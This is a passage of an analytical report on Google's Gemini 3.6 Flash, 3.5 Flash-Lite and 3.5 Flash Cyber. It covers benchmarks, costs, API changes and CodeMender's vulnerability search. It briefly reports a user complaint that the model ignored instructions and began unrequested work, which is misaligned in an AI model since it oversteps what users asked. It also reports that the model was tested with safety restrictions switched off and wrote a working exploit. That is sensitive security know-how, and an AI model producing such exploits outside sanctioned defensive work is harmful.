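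Gemini 3.6 Flash is better at finding passages in long documents, but it does not seem to be much better at reasoning about them. Artificial Analysis did not report a notable change on AA-LCR, a test in its Intelligence Index in which a model has to combine information from several long documents.

CharXiv Reasoning is a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. 3.6 Flash scored one point higher than the older model without tools and 4.5 points higher with them. Tools raised the older model's score by less than a point and the new model's by more than four. This is consistent with Google's description of 3.6 Flash as more likely to run a short program to inspect a problem, which on a chart could mean enlarging a section or measuring a distance.

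### Why the Intelligence Index did not rise

Artificial Analysis gave both Flash models 50 on its Intelligence Index, one point below GPT-5.6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. This flat result doesn't contradict the gains Google reported, because Google and Artificial Analysis mostly used different tests.

The version of the index used in July had ten parts. In its June announcement, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the most weight to GDPval-AA v2 (20%), Terminal-Bench 2.1 (16%), a test of customer service at a bank (14%) and Humanity's Last Exam (12%), a set of very difficult academic questions. The rest covered factual knowledge, science, scientific programming and long documents. Of these ten parts, only GDPval-AA v2 and Terminal-Bench also appear in Google's table. The index doesn't include DeepSWE, MLE-Bench or GDM-MRCR, the tests where 3.6 Flash improved most.

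Even a clear gain on one part of the index raises the total very little. Artificial Analysis converts the GDPval-AA v2 Elo rating to a number between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. The 72-point gain becomes 0.036, or 3.6 points out of 100, and at a weight of 20% it adds only 0.7 points to the index. The model's score on Humanity's Last Exam fell by three points, to 38%, which subtracts about 0.4.

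| Part of the index | Change in score | Weight | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | +3.6 points (72 Elo) | 20% | +0.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | −3 points | 12% | −0.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (using Google's scores) | +1.8 points | 16% | +0.3 |

Together, these three changes would raise the index by about 0.6 points. Artificial Analysis publishes whole numbers, so rounding can hide a rise of that size, and small falls on the other seven parts could cancel it. The choice of tests also affects the result. If DeepSWE had replaced Terminal-Bench at the same weight, the 12-point gain on DeepSWE alone would have added almost two points.

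The score of 50 also can't be compared with the 55 that Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, because the 55 came from an earlier version of the index. Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 5, which uses largely different tests, so recent scores can't be compared with either.

Google chose which tests to report and changed the selection between the two releases. Of the 13 benchmarks in the May card for 3.5 Flash, it kept six in the July card and added DeepSWE and MLE-Bench. It dropped Humanity's Last Exam, the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, two tool-use tests (MCP Atlas and Toolathlon), and tests of financial analysis, image understanding and spatial reasoning.

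A user on Google's developer forum started a thread titled *Flash 3.6 Is WORSE than 3.5*, asking whether the company was picking favorable results and calling on it to publish the missing ones. The drop in score on Humanity's Last Exam gives that suspicion some support. But Google was promoting 3.6 Flash for coding and office work, and the two tests it added are more relevant to coding than an academic exam is.

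The omissions matter most to customers of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google recommends replacing with 3.6 Flash. In May, 3.1 Pro outscored 3.5 Flash on Humanity's Last Exam (44.4% to 40.2%) and ARC-AGI-2 (77.1% to 72.1%). If 3.6 Flash is no better than 3.5 Flash on these tests, customers who use 3.1 Pro for difficult academic questions may get worse answers after switching, even though 3.6 Flash won every comparison in the July card.

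### Weaknesses and user reports

Google acknowledges in its developer guide that human evaluators preferred earlier models for visual layout and styling. It suggests giving 3.6 Flash explicit design guidelines, such as which colors, fonts and spacing to use. The coding benchmarks would not reveal this weakness because they test what a program does, not how it looks.

Web design may therefore be one of the model's weaker uses. Google DeepMind also warns that the model can occasionally be slow or time out, and that it can hallucinate, or present false statements as fact.

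Google reports that customers such as Hebbia and Harvey, which sell AI tools for finance and law, found the model particularly good at reading documents, analyzing charts and drafting reports. Google selected these testimonials and published no measurements with them, but they are consistent with the model's higher scores on charts and office work.

Some users had the opposite experience. The person who started the forum thread agreed that 3.6 Flash was faster but had to run it more often to get a usable result, which put the cost savings in doubt. Another user kept 3.6 Flash for simple questions and preferred 3.5 for coding agents. Users also complained that the model ignored instructions. In one case, it began building a battery monitor that the user had decided to leave for later, while the program was still running on a virtual machine, which has no battery.

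One reply blamed Antigravity, Google's programming tool, and recommended testing the models directly through the API. The original poster answered that the complaint was about Antigravity, where 3.5 Flash worked better. Both models ran in that tool, so it explains the difference only if it harms the newer model more, as the reply suggested. Nobody in the thread posted a controlled test, so it is unclear whether the model, the tool or instructions users had written for 3.5 Flash caused the problem.

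## Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite: faster and more capable, but dearer than its predecessor

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite improved on its predecessor far more than Gemini 3.6 Flash did on its own. Artificial Analysis gave it 36 on the Intelligence Index, up from 25 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the average time per task fell from 1.0 minutes to 0.6. But the average cost per task rose from $0.04 to $0.09. Higher prices explain part of the increase, and the rest probably comes from the new model reading more text when it works as an agent.

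### Small jobs in large numbers

In March, Google DeepMind described 3.1 Flash-Lite as a model for high-volume tasks like translation and classification. The model card for 3.5 Flash-Lite repeats that description and adds agent work.

Document extraction is a typical high-volume job. The model receives an invoice, for example, and returns the supplier, date and total in a fixed format that another program can store. Google's demonstrations include translating and summarizing receipts and collecting product features from a large e-commerce dataset. Each request is simple, but a company may send millions, so small differences in price and speed add up.

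*Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite lost to 3.1 Flash-Lite*, an article by Return Signals, a company that automates customer support for online shops, describes a working example of a subagent. When a shopper asks for a jacket to match some trousers, the main agent passes the request and details such as size and budget to a subagent. The subagent searches the shop's catalog, often several times, and returns a short list of products. A separate program checks every product, price and link against the search results, and the main agent writes the reply. The main agent doesn't have to read everything the subagent looked at, which keeps its own conversation short.

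### Choosing a thinking level

Flash-Lite barely reasons at its default thinking level, minimal, which developers can raise. Google Cloud recommends minimal for extraction, classification and routing (deciding where to send a request), and medium or high for subagents that write code, run commands or call outside services. For reading documents, Google suggests trying both minimal and high, depending on their complexity.

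Return Signals tested three levels, first on 13 catalog tasks that the subagent did alone and then on full conversations with a simulated shopper. The costs it reports cover only the subagent and include failed tasks.

| Thinking level of 3.5 Flash-Lite | Catalog tasks passed | Cost per pass | Seconds per pass | Full conversations passed | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 11 of 13 | 1.5 cents | 6.6 | 91.4% | 3.4 cents |
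| Medium | 13 of 13 | 1.8 cents | 5.5 | 88.6% | 4.2 cents |
| High | 13 of 13 | 2.3 cents | 13.9 | 91.4% | 5.2 cents |

On the catalog tasks, the medium thinking level fixed both failures and cost about 20% more per success, while the high level only added time and cost. In full conversations, extra thinking raised the cost by up to half without improving the results. The samples are too small to establish which level is best, but they show why a developer should test the levels before paying for more reasoning.

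Most published scores for the model come from tests at the high thinking level. Agentpedia (2026), a guide for developers, reports that Google used this level in its own tests unless it stated otherwise, and Artificial Analysis used it too. Customers who keep the default level will probably pay less but get weaker results on difficult tasks. Google says the model is significantly better than 3.1 Flash-Lite across thinking levels, but the model card gives only one score per test.

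### Large gains in agent work, small ones elsewhere

The model card compares 3.5 Flash-Lite with its predecessor and with small models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Benchmark | 3.5 Flash-Lite | 3.1 Flash-Lite | OpenAI GPT-5.4 mini | Anthropic Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, public set | 54.2% | 38.3% | 54.4% | 39.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 54.0% | 31.0% | 59.2% | 44.2% |
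| MLE-Bench | 39.2% | 22.0% | — | — |
| GDPval-AA v2 (Elo) | 1140 | 642 | 1171 | 907 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 74.0% | 54.3% | 72.1% | 50.7% |
| CharXiv Reasoning, no tools | 74.5% | 73.2% | 80.3% | 61.7% |
| CharXiv Reasoning, with tools | 76.5% | 75.6% | — | — |
| GDM-MRCR v2, 128K tokens | 72.2% | 60.1% | 42.7% | 35.3% |
| GDM-MRCR v2, 1M tokens | 21.3% | 12.3% | — | — |
| Input price per million tokens | $0.30 | $0.25 | $0.75 | $1.00 |
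| Output price per million tokens | $2.50 | $1.50 | $4.50 | $5.00 |

The 498-point gain in office work is enormous. By the Elo formula, judges should prefer the new model's work about 95% of the time.

Three agent tests account for about 9.7 of the 11 points gained on the Intelligence Index: about 5.0 from office work, 3.6 from Terminal-Bench and 1.1 from a test of customer service at a bank. The other seven tests make up half of the index but add only about 1.3 points, so scores on them rose by less than three points on average. Google reports 18% for the new model on Humanity's Last Exam, up from the 16% it reported for 3.1 Flash-Lite in March. Chart reading also hardly changed. People who use Flash-Lite mainly to answer questions may notice little difference.

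Flash-Lite is still weak at some of the work where it improved most. It completes only 16.5% of the bank tasks. It trails Gemini 3.6 Flash by 24 points on Terminal-Bench, and the larger model should win about 83% of office work comparisons between the two. The gap on SWE-Bench Pro is only 4.5 points, though many of that benchmark's tasks are faulty.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scores higher than Gemini 3 Flash, which costs more per token, on SWE-Bench Pro (54.2% to 49.6%) and computer use (74.0% to 65.1%). Its gains over Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has the same price, are less even. Chart reading improved by 11 points and the 128K long-text score by 18. But at a million tokens, the new model is practically no better than 2.5 Flash, which scored 21.0% according to The Decoder's *Google's fastest and cheapest model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got smarter*. In the forum thread *Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite is NOT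 an adequate replacement*, a developer who had tried the model for several days found it less reliable than 2.5 Flash as a research assistant. This is one person's impression, but it is consistent with gains that are mostly outside research questions.

The testing company Vals AI (2026) also ran the model at the high setting. The model scored 75% on SWE-bench Verified, an older test of software repair, but only 36.7% on Vals AI's own index, where it ranked 32nd of 46 models.

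### Small rivals, but not new ones

3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini are close on programming and office work. GPT-5.4 mini is ahead by five points on Terminal-Bench and six on charts, while Flash-Lite is slightly better at computer use and almost 30 points better at finding passages in long texts. Flash-Lite costs 40% as much as GPT-5.4 mini for input and 56% as much for output. It beats Claude Haiku 4.5 on every test where both have scores, at half the output price or less.

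Neither rival was new in July. Google had already compared 3.1 Flash-Lite with Haiku 4.5 in March, and Artificial Analysis was using GPT-5.4 mini for comparison in May. Google compared 3.6 Flash with the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 in a table published the same day. It may have wanted small models for the Flash-Lite table, but customers choosing a model in July could also consider the newer ones.

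Some of those were open models. Artificial Analysis scored DeepSeek V4 Flash at 40 and Nemotron 3 Ultra at 38, both above Flash-Lite. In June, it had given DeepSeek V4 Pro, a larger open model, a score of 44 at $0.04 per task, less than half of Flash-Lite's cost. Google's table includes none of these three models.

### Faster because it writes less

Artificial Analysis measured 3.5 Flash-Lite at 350 output tokens per second before launch. Its predecessor was about as fast, at 363 in The Decoder's March report. The new model finishes tasks sooner because it writes about 13,000 tokens per task instead of 20,000. At 350 tokens per second, 13,000 tokens take about 37 seconds.

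The speed advantage disappears on harder work. Artificial Analysis reports that 3.5 Flash-Lite took 1.5 minutes per task on the version of the Intelligence Index in use in November, compared with 0.8 for 3.1 Flash-Lite. The newer model scored 12 and the older one 6. A likely reason for the longer time is that 3.5 Flash-Lite keeps working on long tasks that its predecessor abandons.

### Whether it is cheaper

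Flash-Lite has become more expensive with each version, although Axios and SiliconANGLE both called the new models cheaper in their headlines. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, and the output price has since risen sixfold over two versions. Google calls 3.5 Flash-Lite its "most cost-effective 3.5-class model", which is true because the only other public model in the class was the much more expensive Gemini 3.5 Flash. In September, Google limited the 2.5 models to people who had already used them and directed new projects to 3.5 Flash-Lite or the later Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Tech Dev Notes, which tracks Google's documentation.

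The increase in cost since 3.1 Flash-Lite depends on how much output the model generates. Suppose a company runs simple extraction on a million documents, each with 3,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens. The bill would rise from $1,200 to $1,650, or 38%. Gemini 3.6 Flash would cost $6,750 at its launch price. Audio input is now cheaper because Google charges the same rate for all kinds of input. An hour of speech, about 115,000 tokens, used to cost 5.8 cents to process as input and now costs 3.5 cents.

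Agent work became more expensive for a different reason. The table splits the cost of the average Intelligence Index task into output cost, calculated from the published token counts and prices, and input cost, which is the remainder.

| Average task at the high thinking level | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 20,000 | 13,000 |
| Output cost (calculated) | 3.0 cents | 3.3 cents |
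| Input cost, including cached input (remainder) | 1.0 cent | 5.7 cents |
| Total cost (measured) | 4 cents | 9 cents |

The lower token count almost offsets the higher output price, so nearly all of the increase in spending is on input. The figures are small and rounded, but even with the largest possible rounding error, input spending at least tripled, while the input price rose by only 20%. The new model must therefore have processed much more input, or more of its input was billed at full price because less of it was cached.

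Artificial Analysis attributes the higher cost to the new prices, but they account for only a little over two of the five extra cents, since the new model's average task would have cost about 6.7 cents at the old prices. The rest appears to come from extra input. This is an inference, because the launch article gives no input counts, but the November measurements support it. Multiplying speed by time gives about 29,000 output tokens per task for 3.5 Flash-Lite and 15,000 for its predecessor. That output would cost about 7 of the new model's 69 cents per task and 2 of the older model's 19, so almost all of the 50-cent difference is input. This would happen if the older model stops before finishing long tasks.

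On its product page, Google DeepMind claims that 3.5 Flash-Lite has a "stronger price-to-performance ratio" than 3.1 Flash-Lite. At the high thinking level, the July index doesn't support this claim, because the score rose by 44% while the cost rose by about 125%. A customer may still find the price worthwhile if the older model couldn't do the job.

If the older model already does the job, switching can cost more. In Return Signals' full conversations, 3.1 Flash-Lite at medium passed 97.1% of tasks at 2.2 cents per success. The best result for 3.5 Flash-Lite was 91.4%, at 3.4 cents or more. The percentages fit a total of 35 tasks, though the company describes 42 conversations, so the models probably differed by only two tasks. The cost gap is more convincing, because 3.5 Flash-Lite at every level cost at least 50% more per success than 3.1 Flash-Lite at medium. The new model was cheaper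 only when both ran at high, because 3.1 Flash-Lite used far more tokens there and cost 9.4 cents per success.

### Twenty-five web designs

Flash-Lite can save money when Gemini 3.6 Flash delegates work to it, as in Google's demonstration with 25 web designs. If each design takes 13,000 output tokens, the average on the Intelligence Index, the set takes 325,000. Those tokens cost about $0.81 on Flash-Lite, compared with $2.44 on 3.6 Flash at its launch price.

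The orchestrator, 3.6 Flash, also has to read the designs to compare them. If 8,000 of each design's tokens are the finished page and the rest is hidden reasoning, reading all 25 takes 200,000 tokens and adds $0.30. Some designs may also need redoing, but even if 3.6 Flash had to replace half of them, the writing would cost $2.03, still less than $2.44.

The speed comes mainly from running the subagents at the same time. One design takes 37 seconds at 350 tokens per second, so 25 subagents could finish in under a minute. A single Flash-Lite agent writing all 25 designs one after another would need more than 15 minutes.

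This arrangement saves less under Google's August discount, which halved the price of 3.6 Flash. At that price, 3.6 Flash can write all 25 designs for $1.22, while Flash-Lite still costs $0.81. Using Flash-Lite therefore saves money only if 3.6 Flash has to replace no more than a third of the designs.

### What developers gain and lose in the API

Both public models came with changes to the Gemini API that can affect existing software. The most important change concerns sampling, the way a model picks each token from a list of candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the model favors the most likely candidate. If two candidates have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to about 69% and 31%. At 0, the model always picks the most likely candidate. Two related settings, top-k and top-p,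 exclude unlikely candidates.

The new models ignore all three settings. Developers who extract data often set the temperature to 0 so that the same document gives the same result each time, which makes errors easier to reproduce. Others raise it to get more varied ideas. Google recommends writing explicit rules into the system instruction, the standing directions sent with a request. Rules can narrow the range of acceptable answers, but the model still picks among them at random.

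Developers may not notice the change at first. In *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature*, the software developer Schmalbach points out that an old request can remain valid while the controls it relies on stop working. Google says future models will return an error instead. Google Cloud warns that Flash-Lite already returns an error for two other settings, the frequency and presence penalties, which discourage repetition.

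The API also rejects prefilled replies, in which the developer writes the first words of the answer and the model continues. Developers could start a reply with "Translation:" to keep the model from adding an introduction, or with an opening brace to push it to write JSON, a common data format. Google now recommends a system instruction or its structured output feature, which makes the reply follow a format the developer defines. These alternatives work well for data extraction but are less useful for resuming a reply that stopped halfway, which developers could previously do by sending back the unfinished text.

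Customers who move from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Flash-Lite lose two more controls. They have to choose one of the thinking levels instead of setting a numerical limit on reasoning tokens, and they can no longer ask for several alternative replies in one request.

In return, developers get a model with computer use built in. Until June, Google offered it only in a separate Gemini 2.5 model, according to *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* (Quiros, 2026). Google's *Computer use* explains that the developer's program sends the model a screenshot, and the model suggests an action, such as a click at a certain position. The program carries out the action and sends a new screenshot, repeating these steps until the task is finished. Google can also block an action or flag it as needing the user's approval. Developers still have to build the part that clicks and types, and Google advises running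 it in an isolated environment to limit the damage from mistakes.

Google's documentation at launch was inconsistent about whether Flash-Lite supported computer use. The announcement and the developer guide listed it as a built-in tool, but the model page listed it as "Not supported". The model's 74% score on OSWorld-Verified shows that it can operate a computer, so the model page may have been wrong. Agentpedia advised developers to check that the tool worked before relying on it.

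## How Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber searches code for vulnerabilities

Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber runs inside Google's CodeMender agent, where it examines the same software many times for security flaws, at a low cost per attempt. In Google's own tests, the model found more flaws than Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Google has not published how many false alarms the model raises or how often developers accept its repairs.

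### CodeMender before Flash Cyber

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit, for example to read private data or take over a computer. In *Introducing CodeMender*, Popa and Flynn (2025) presented the CodeMender agent as a way to keep up with AI systems that were finding vulnerabilities faster than people could fix them. In its first six months of development, CodeMender produced 72 security fixes that Google contributed to open-source projects, some with as many as 4.5 million lines of code.

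The first version ran on Gemini Deep Think models, which reason at length before answering. Google gave them a debugger, a code browser and tools for static analysis, dynamic analysis and fuzzing. Static analysis examines code without running it, and dynamic analysis examines a program as it runs. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether any make it crash.

These tools help because a crash often happens far from the mistake that caused it. In one of Google's examples, the crash report showed a program writing past the end of a block of memory, but the mistake was in how the program tracked nested elements while reading an XML file. CodeMender traced the crash to that mistake and fixed it by changing a few lines.

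CodeMender can also make code safer before anyone finds a flaw in it. Google used it to add annotations to parts of libwebp, a widely used image library, so that the compiler would insert memory access checks. Attackers had exploited a memory error in libwebp a few years earlier to break into iPhones. Popa and Flynn say the checks would have made that error impossible to exploit.

Google's researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it to a project.

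### From scan to patch

CodeMender is a harness built for security work. According to Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview*, it consists of an agent on Google's servers and a program on the customer's machine. The agent decides what to do, and the program opens files, compiles code and runs tests. The program sends Google the pieces of code that the agent needs, but not the whole codebase.

CodeMender begins by searching for flaws. A program can follow different sequences of instructions, called code paths, depending on the conditions it meets. Twenty independent yes-or-no conditions allow more than a million paths, and a dangerous mistake may affect only a few of them. CodeMender therefore calls Flash Cyber many times so that its subagents can examine more paths. Customers can also import suspected flaws from other scanning software and explain how their application works, which helps CodeMender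 judge which flaws matter.

Next, CodeMender checks whether a suspected flaw is real. *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026) explains that the agent builds a test attack and runs it in an isolated environment that the customer manages. If the attack works, the developers know the flaw is a real risk and can fix it before less urgent ones.

CodeMender then writes a patch and tests it. A language model acting as a judge checks that the patch does not break anything that worked before. The customer's developers see which lines would change and must approve the patch before it goes into the codebase.

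The subagents combine their findings into a single report. Google has not explained how CodeMender divides a codebase among them, how it merges duplicate findings or how many calls it makes in an ordinary scan.

### What Google trained the model on

Flash Cyber is a version of 3.5 Flash that Google trained further, or fine-tuned, on examples of vulnerabilities. Popa and Flynn name two sources that help Google select good examples. One is OSV.dev, a Google database of more than 700,000 vulnerabilities in open-source software. The other is more than ten years of results from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source programs.

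OSS-Fuzz is useful for training because it keeps a record of each flaw from discovery to repair. It saves the input that caused the crash, reports the problem to the developers and keeps checking whether they have fixed it. Google can match the faulty version of a program with the repaired version and an input that crashes only the faulty one. A model could learn from these examples to find, confirm and patch flaws, though Google hasn't said exactly how it used the records.

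Google says the model also learned to use standard security tools, read very large codebases such as Chromium (the open-source basis of Chrome) and work on one problem for hours. Google has not published the number of training examples or the training method.

### Why many cheap calls can beat one expensive call

A large model may be more likely to spot a flaw in one attempt, but a small model allows more attempts for the same money. Suppose one call finds a particular flaw with probability p. If the calls succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one of k calls finds it is:

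1 − (1 − p)^k

A single call misses the flaw with probability 1 − p, so all k calls miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.4, five calls all miss about 8% of the time, so at least one finds the flaw about 92% of the time. A large model that costs five times as much per call would need a 92% chance of finding the flaw in one call to do as well for the same money.

Google says Flash Cyber costs less per token than larger models. But Google had not published a price at launch, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026), so outsiders could not calculate how many Flash Cyber calls would cost the same as one call to a rival model.

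The formula is also too optimistic because calls to the same model are not independent. If the model analyzes a piece of code incorrectly once, it will probably do so again. The table shows the size of this effect. In every row, a single call finds 40% of the flaws on average.

| How hard the flaws are for the model | 1 call | 2 calls | 5 calls | 10 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each flaw has a 40% chance per call | 40% | 64% | 92% | 99% |
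| Half have a 70% chance, half have 10% | 40% | 55% | 70% | 83% |
| Half have an 80% chance, half have none | 40% | 48% | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, further calls add almost nothing after the second. Only a different model or tool could find the remaining half.

The same effect appears in *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which tested four agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on a large set of known vulnerabilities. The best agent solved a little over 9% of the tasks, and the others did about as well. If their successes had been independent, the four together would have solved roughly 30%, but they solved 18.4%. That is nearly twice the best single result, though much less than the formula predicts. The four agents also used different tools and instructions, so the successes of repeated calls from one agent would probably overlap even more.

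Popa and Flynn report that Flash Cyber keeps finding new vulnerabilities as the number of calls increases, whereas basic models can get stuck finding the same issue repeatedly. That suggests the table's last row doesn't describe Flash Cyber, but they give no figures for how quickly the gains shrink.

Repeated calls produce more false alarms too. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, 10 of them flawed, and each call wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. One call finds 4 real flaws and raises about 50 false alarms. Five independent calls find 9 real flaws but raise about 220 false alarms. Developers checking all of these by hand would spend nearly all their time on sound code.

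CodeMender's test attacks can remove most of the false alarms without a human's help, but they may also discard a real flaw that the agent fails to trigger. They work especially well for memory errors, because developers can build a program with sanitizers, which are checks that stop the program when it misuses memory. Sanitizers do not catch mistakes in a program's logic, such as a web page that shows one customer another customer's invoices.

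### The CyberGym result

CyberGym, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues built, contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. The agent receives the code from before the repair and a short description of the flaw, which typically includes its type and rough location. It must write an input that triggers the flaw, and it passes only if that input crashes the old version but not the repaired one. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report.

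The best result in the 2025 paper was 22%, by OpenAI's GPT-5. SiliconANGLE's *Google launches two Gemini 3.8 models with cutting-edge reasoning capabilities* (2026) gives much higher scores for newer models: 83.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 86.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which succeeded 3.5 Flash Cyber in September.

In their announcement, Popa and Flynn call 3.5 Flash Cyber's score "competitive" and give the number only in a chart. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber sfida Mythos 5 e GPT-5.5-Cyber* describes the result as better than Claude Mythos Preview's and close to those of Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. If the scores of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not change between July and September, Flash Cyber probably scored in the low 80s.

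The comparison favors Google, so the score is less remarkable for a small model than it looks. CodeMender could call Flash Cyber up to five times before submitting its answer. Google still labels the result pass@1, which normally means a single attempt, because it counts only the final report as an attempt. Google took the scores for rival models from those models' developers, who may have used different harnesses and allowed fewer calls. The chart therefore compares combinations of models and harnesses, and it can't show how good Flash Cyber is on its own.

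CyberGym also suits repeated calls because the agent can run each input on the old version of the program and see whether it crashes, so it can usually tell a good attempt from a bad one before submitting it. In an ordinary scan, the agent doesn't know whether a flaw exists and has to deal with many more false leads.

The description makes the task much easier. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the flaws with it, but only 3.5% when Wang and colleagues withheld it. In its standard form, CyberGym mainly tests whether an agent can reproduce a flaw that someone else has already found, although Google has described it as a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities.

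A more serious concern is that Flash Cyber may have been trained on some of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym. They all come from OSS-Fuzz, whose results Google used in preparing the model. About 91% of them date from before August 2024, and Gemini 3.5 Flash has a knowledge cutoff of January 2025. Wang and colleagues compared four models' scores on older and newer vulnerabilities and found no clear sign that earlier exposure in training had raised them. But those were general models, and Google trained Flash Cyber specifically on security work. Popa and Flynn do not say whether Google removed CyberGym's vulnerabilities from the training data.

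In *Recall, not reasoning*, Compagna (2026) found that coding agents tested on security repairs sometimes recalled a patch the original developers had published instead of working one out. The three models tested included Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google turned into Flash Cyber.

Popa and Flynn say CyberGym has "hundreds" of vulnerabilities, and Wang and colleagues offer a random subset of 300 for cheaper testing. If Google used that subset, a score in the low 80s has a margin of error of about four points, so the small gaps between the leading models mean very little.

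CyberGym does not test patching, which is half of CodeMender's purpose. It also covers only memory errors, mostly in programs written in C and C++. Google, Microsoft and Mozilla have each reported that memory errors make up more than 70% of serious vulnerabilities, but many companies write most of their software in other languages. In June, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) introduced a broader benchmark of 920 vulnerabilities that an agent has to find, trigger and repair. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* acknowledges CyberGym's limit to C and C++ and adds an internal test in 20 languages and an outside test of patching.

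### Tests on browser code

Google also tested Flash Cyber on large, complicated programs, mainly web browsers, with the model's safety restrictions switched off. The results therefore show what the model can do when it doesn't refuse requests.

Big Sleep, a Google team that uses AI to find vulnerabilities, assembled a test set of critical, hard-to-find flaws in programs such as Chrome and Apple's Safari. Flash Cyber clearly beat both 3.5 Flash and the newer 3.6 Flash on this set, and SiliconANGLE reports that it also beat Claude Opus 4.6. The result suggests that security training helped more with this kind of work than the general improvements in 3.6 Flash did. Google says Big Sleep built the evaluation independently, but the team is part of Google, and outsiders can't inspect the tasks.

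The test on Chrome's commit scanning is the best protected against memorized answers. Chrome's developers scan commits, or recorded changes to the codebase, for new vulnerabilities. Google tested the models on vulnerabilities it had never disclosed publicly, so no model could have learned about them from the internet. Flash Cyber again did much better than 3.5 Flash. If Google also kept these vulnerabilities out of its own training data, Flash Cyber's advantage is unlikely to come entirely from remembering old flaws.

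When scanning a commit rather than a whole program, the model can concentrate on the code that has just changed and what the change affects, but it has to be fast and cheap enough to run repeatedly. That gives a small model an advantage, even if a larger one would catch slightly more vulnerabilities.

Google gives the most detailed numbers for V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Each model had the same number of calls, and Google counted the different confirmed issues each one found.

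| Model | Confirmed issues in V8 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | 55 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 |

Flash Cyber found 55 issues, 17% more than 3.5 Flash and 53% more than Opus 4.6. It found ten that neither of the other models did. Since 3.5 Flash found 47 issues, and Flash Cyber also found at most 45 of those, Flash Cyber missed at least two. A team that wanted to find as many flaws as possible would do better to run several models than to rely on the best one.

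Giving each model the same number of calls is a fairly strict test for a small model, because an equal budget would probably have bought Flash Cyber more calls than Opus 4.6. However, 3.5 Flash already found 11 more issues than Opus 4.6 without special training. The training added eight, and Google published no margin of error, so it is unclear whether a second run would give the same gap. Google also did not publish the number of calls, the severity of the issues or how many reports were wrong.

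### Why Google compared it with Claude Opus 4.6

Opus 4.6 was not Anthropic's newest model in July. Popa and Flynn explain that Google left later versions of rival models out of the Chrome comparison because their built-in safety restrictions made them refuse the tasks. These refusals don't show whether the models could have found the flaws.

Opus 4.6 was still a reasonable choice among general-purpose models. *Cyber Model Arena*, a ranking by the Google-owned security company Wiz, puts it first among general agents, with an overall success rate of 47.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 47.0%, and the newer Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.8%.

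Anthropic and OpenAI had stronger competing models that they had built or released for security work. On a test of exploiting known flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at least partly in 84% of attempts, compared with 15.2% for Opus 4.6, according to *Firefox 147*, an online summary of the results. Exploiting known flaws is different from finding new ones, so this doesn't show that Mythos Preview would have won on V8, but it does show that beating Opus 4.6 is weak evidence of how Flash Cyber compares with the best security models. Google compared Flash Cyber with those models only in the CyberGym chart.

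Refusals are also a problem for Google's own customers. Google Cloud now warns that its general Gemini 4 models may block requests to verify a vulnerability, and it recommends a cyber model for that step. A model like Flash Cyber is therefore useful partly because it will do work that an equally capable general model would refuse.

### Use at Google and outside criticism

Google already uses Flash Cyber to find and fix vulnerabilities in the code of Chrome, Android, YouTube, its cloud services and its advertising business. Its cloud security researchers once used the model to find several serious flaws in two hours, including one in a sensitive service already in use. The model also wrote a reliable attack for that flaw, which shows how useful it could be to an attacker. Google has not said how many vulnerabilities the model has found in total or how many of its patches developers accepted.

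Popa and Flynn also say early testers told them that Flash Cyber was much better than 3.5 Flash. The testers came from Wiz and Google Cloud's own security staff, so this feedback comes from inside the company.

Gerstenhaber and Viernickel quote several outside customers of CodeMender. The trading company Robinhood, for example, said CodeMender "consistently identified critical vulnerabilities" that Robinhood's other AI tools had missed. But these customers probably used CodeMender with a general Gemini model, because Flash Cyber was not yet available to partners when Google published the quotes. The quotes are therefore better evidence for the design of the harness than for the abilities of the new model.

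TechRepublic criticized Google for leaving out the numbers that a security team would need most: the false-positive rate, the share of patches that developers accept and how often a patch breaks something else. Google had also published no independent tests on software in everyday use. TechRepublic advised companies to run CodeMender in an isolated environment, have people review its patches and keep a way to undo them.

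Google has also yet to demonstrate the model's speed outside its own systems. TechRepublic cites an estimate by the security company Mandiant that attackers now exploit vulnerabilities an average of seven days before a patch is available. A faster search helps only if the repair also reaches users sooner, which depends on how quickly developers can review the patch, release it and get customers to install it.

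## Who may use Flash Cyber, and how it compares with Anthropic's Mythos

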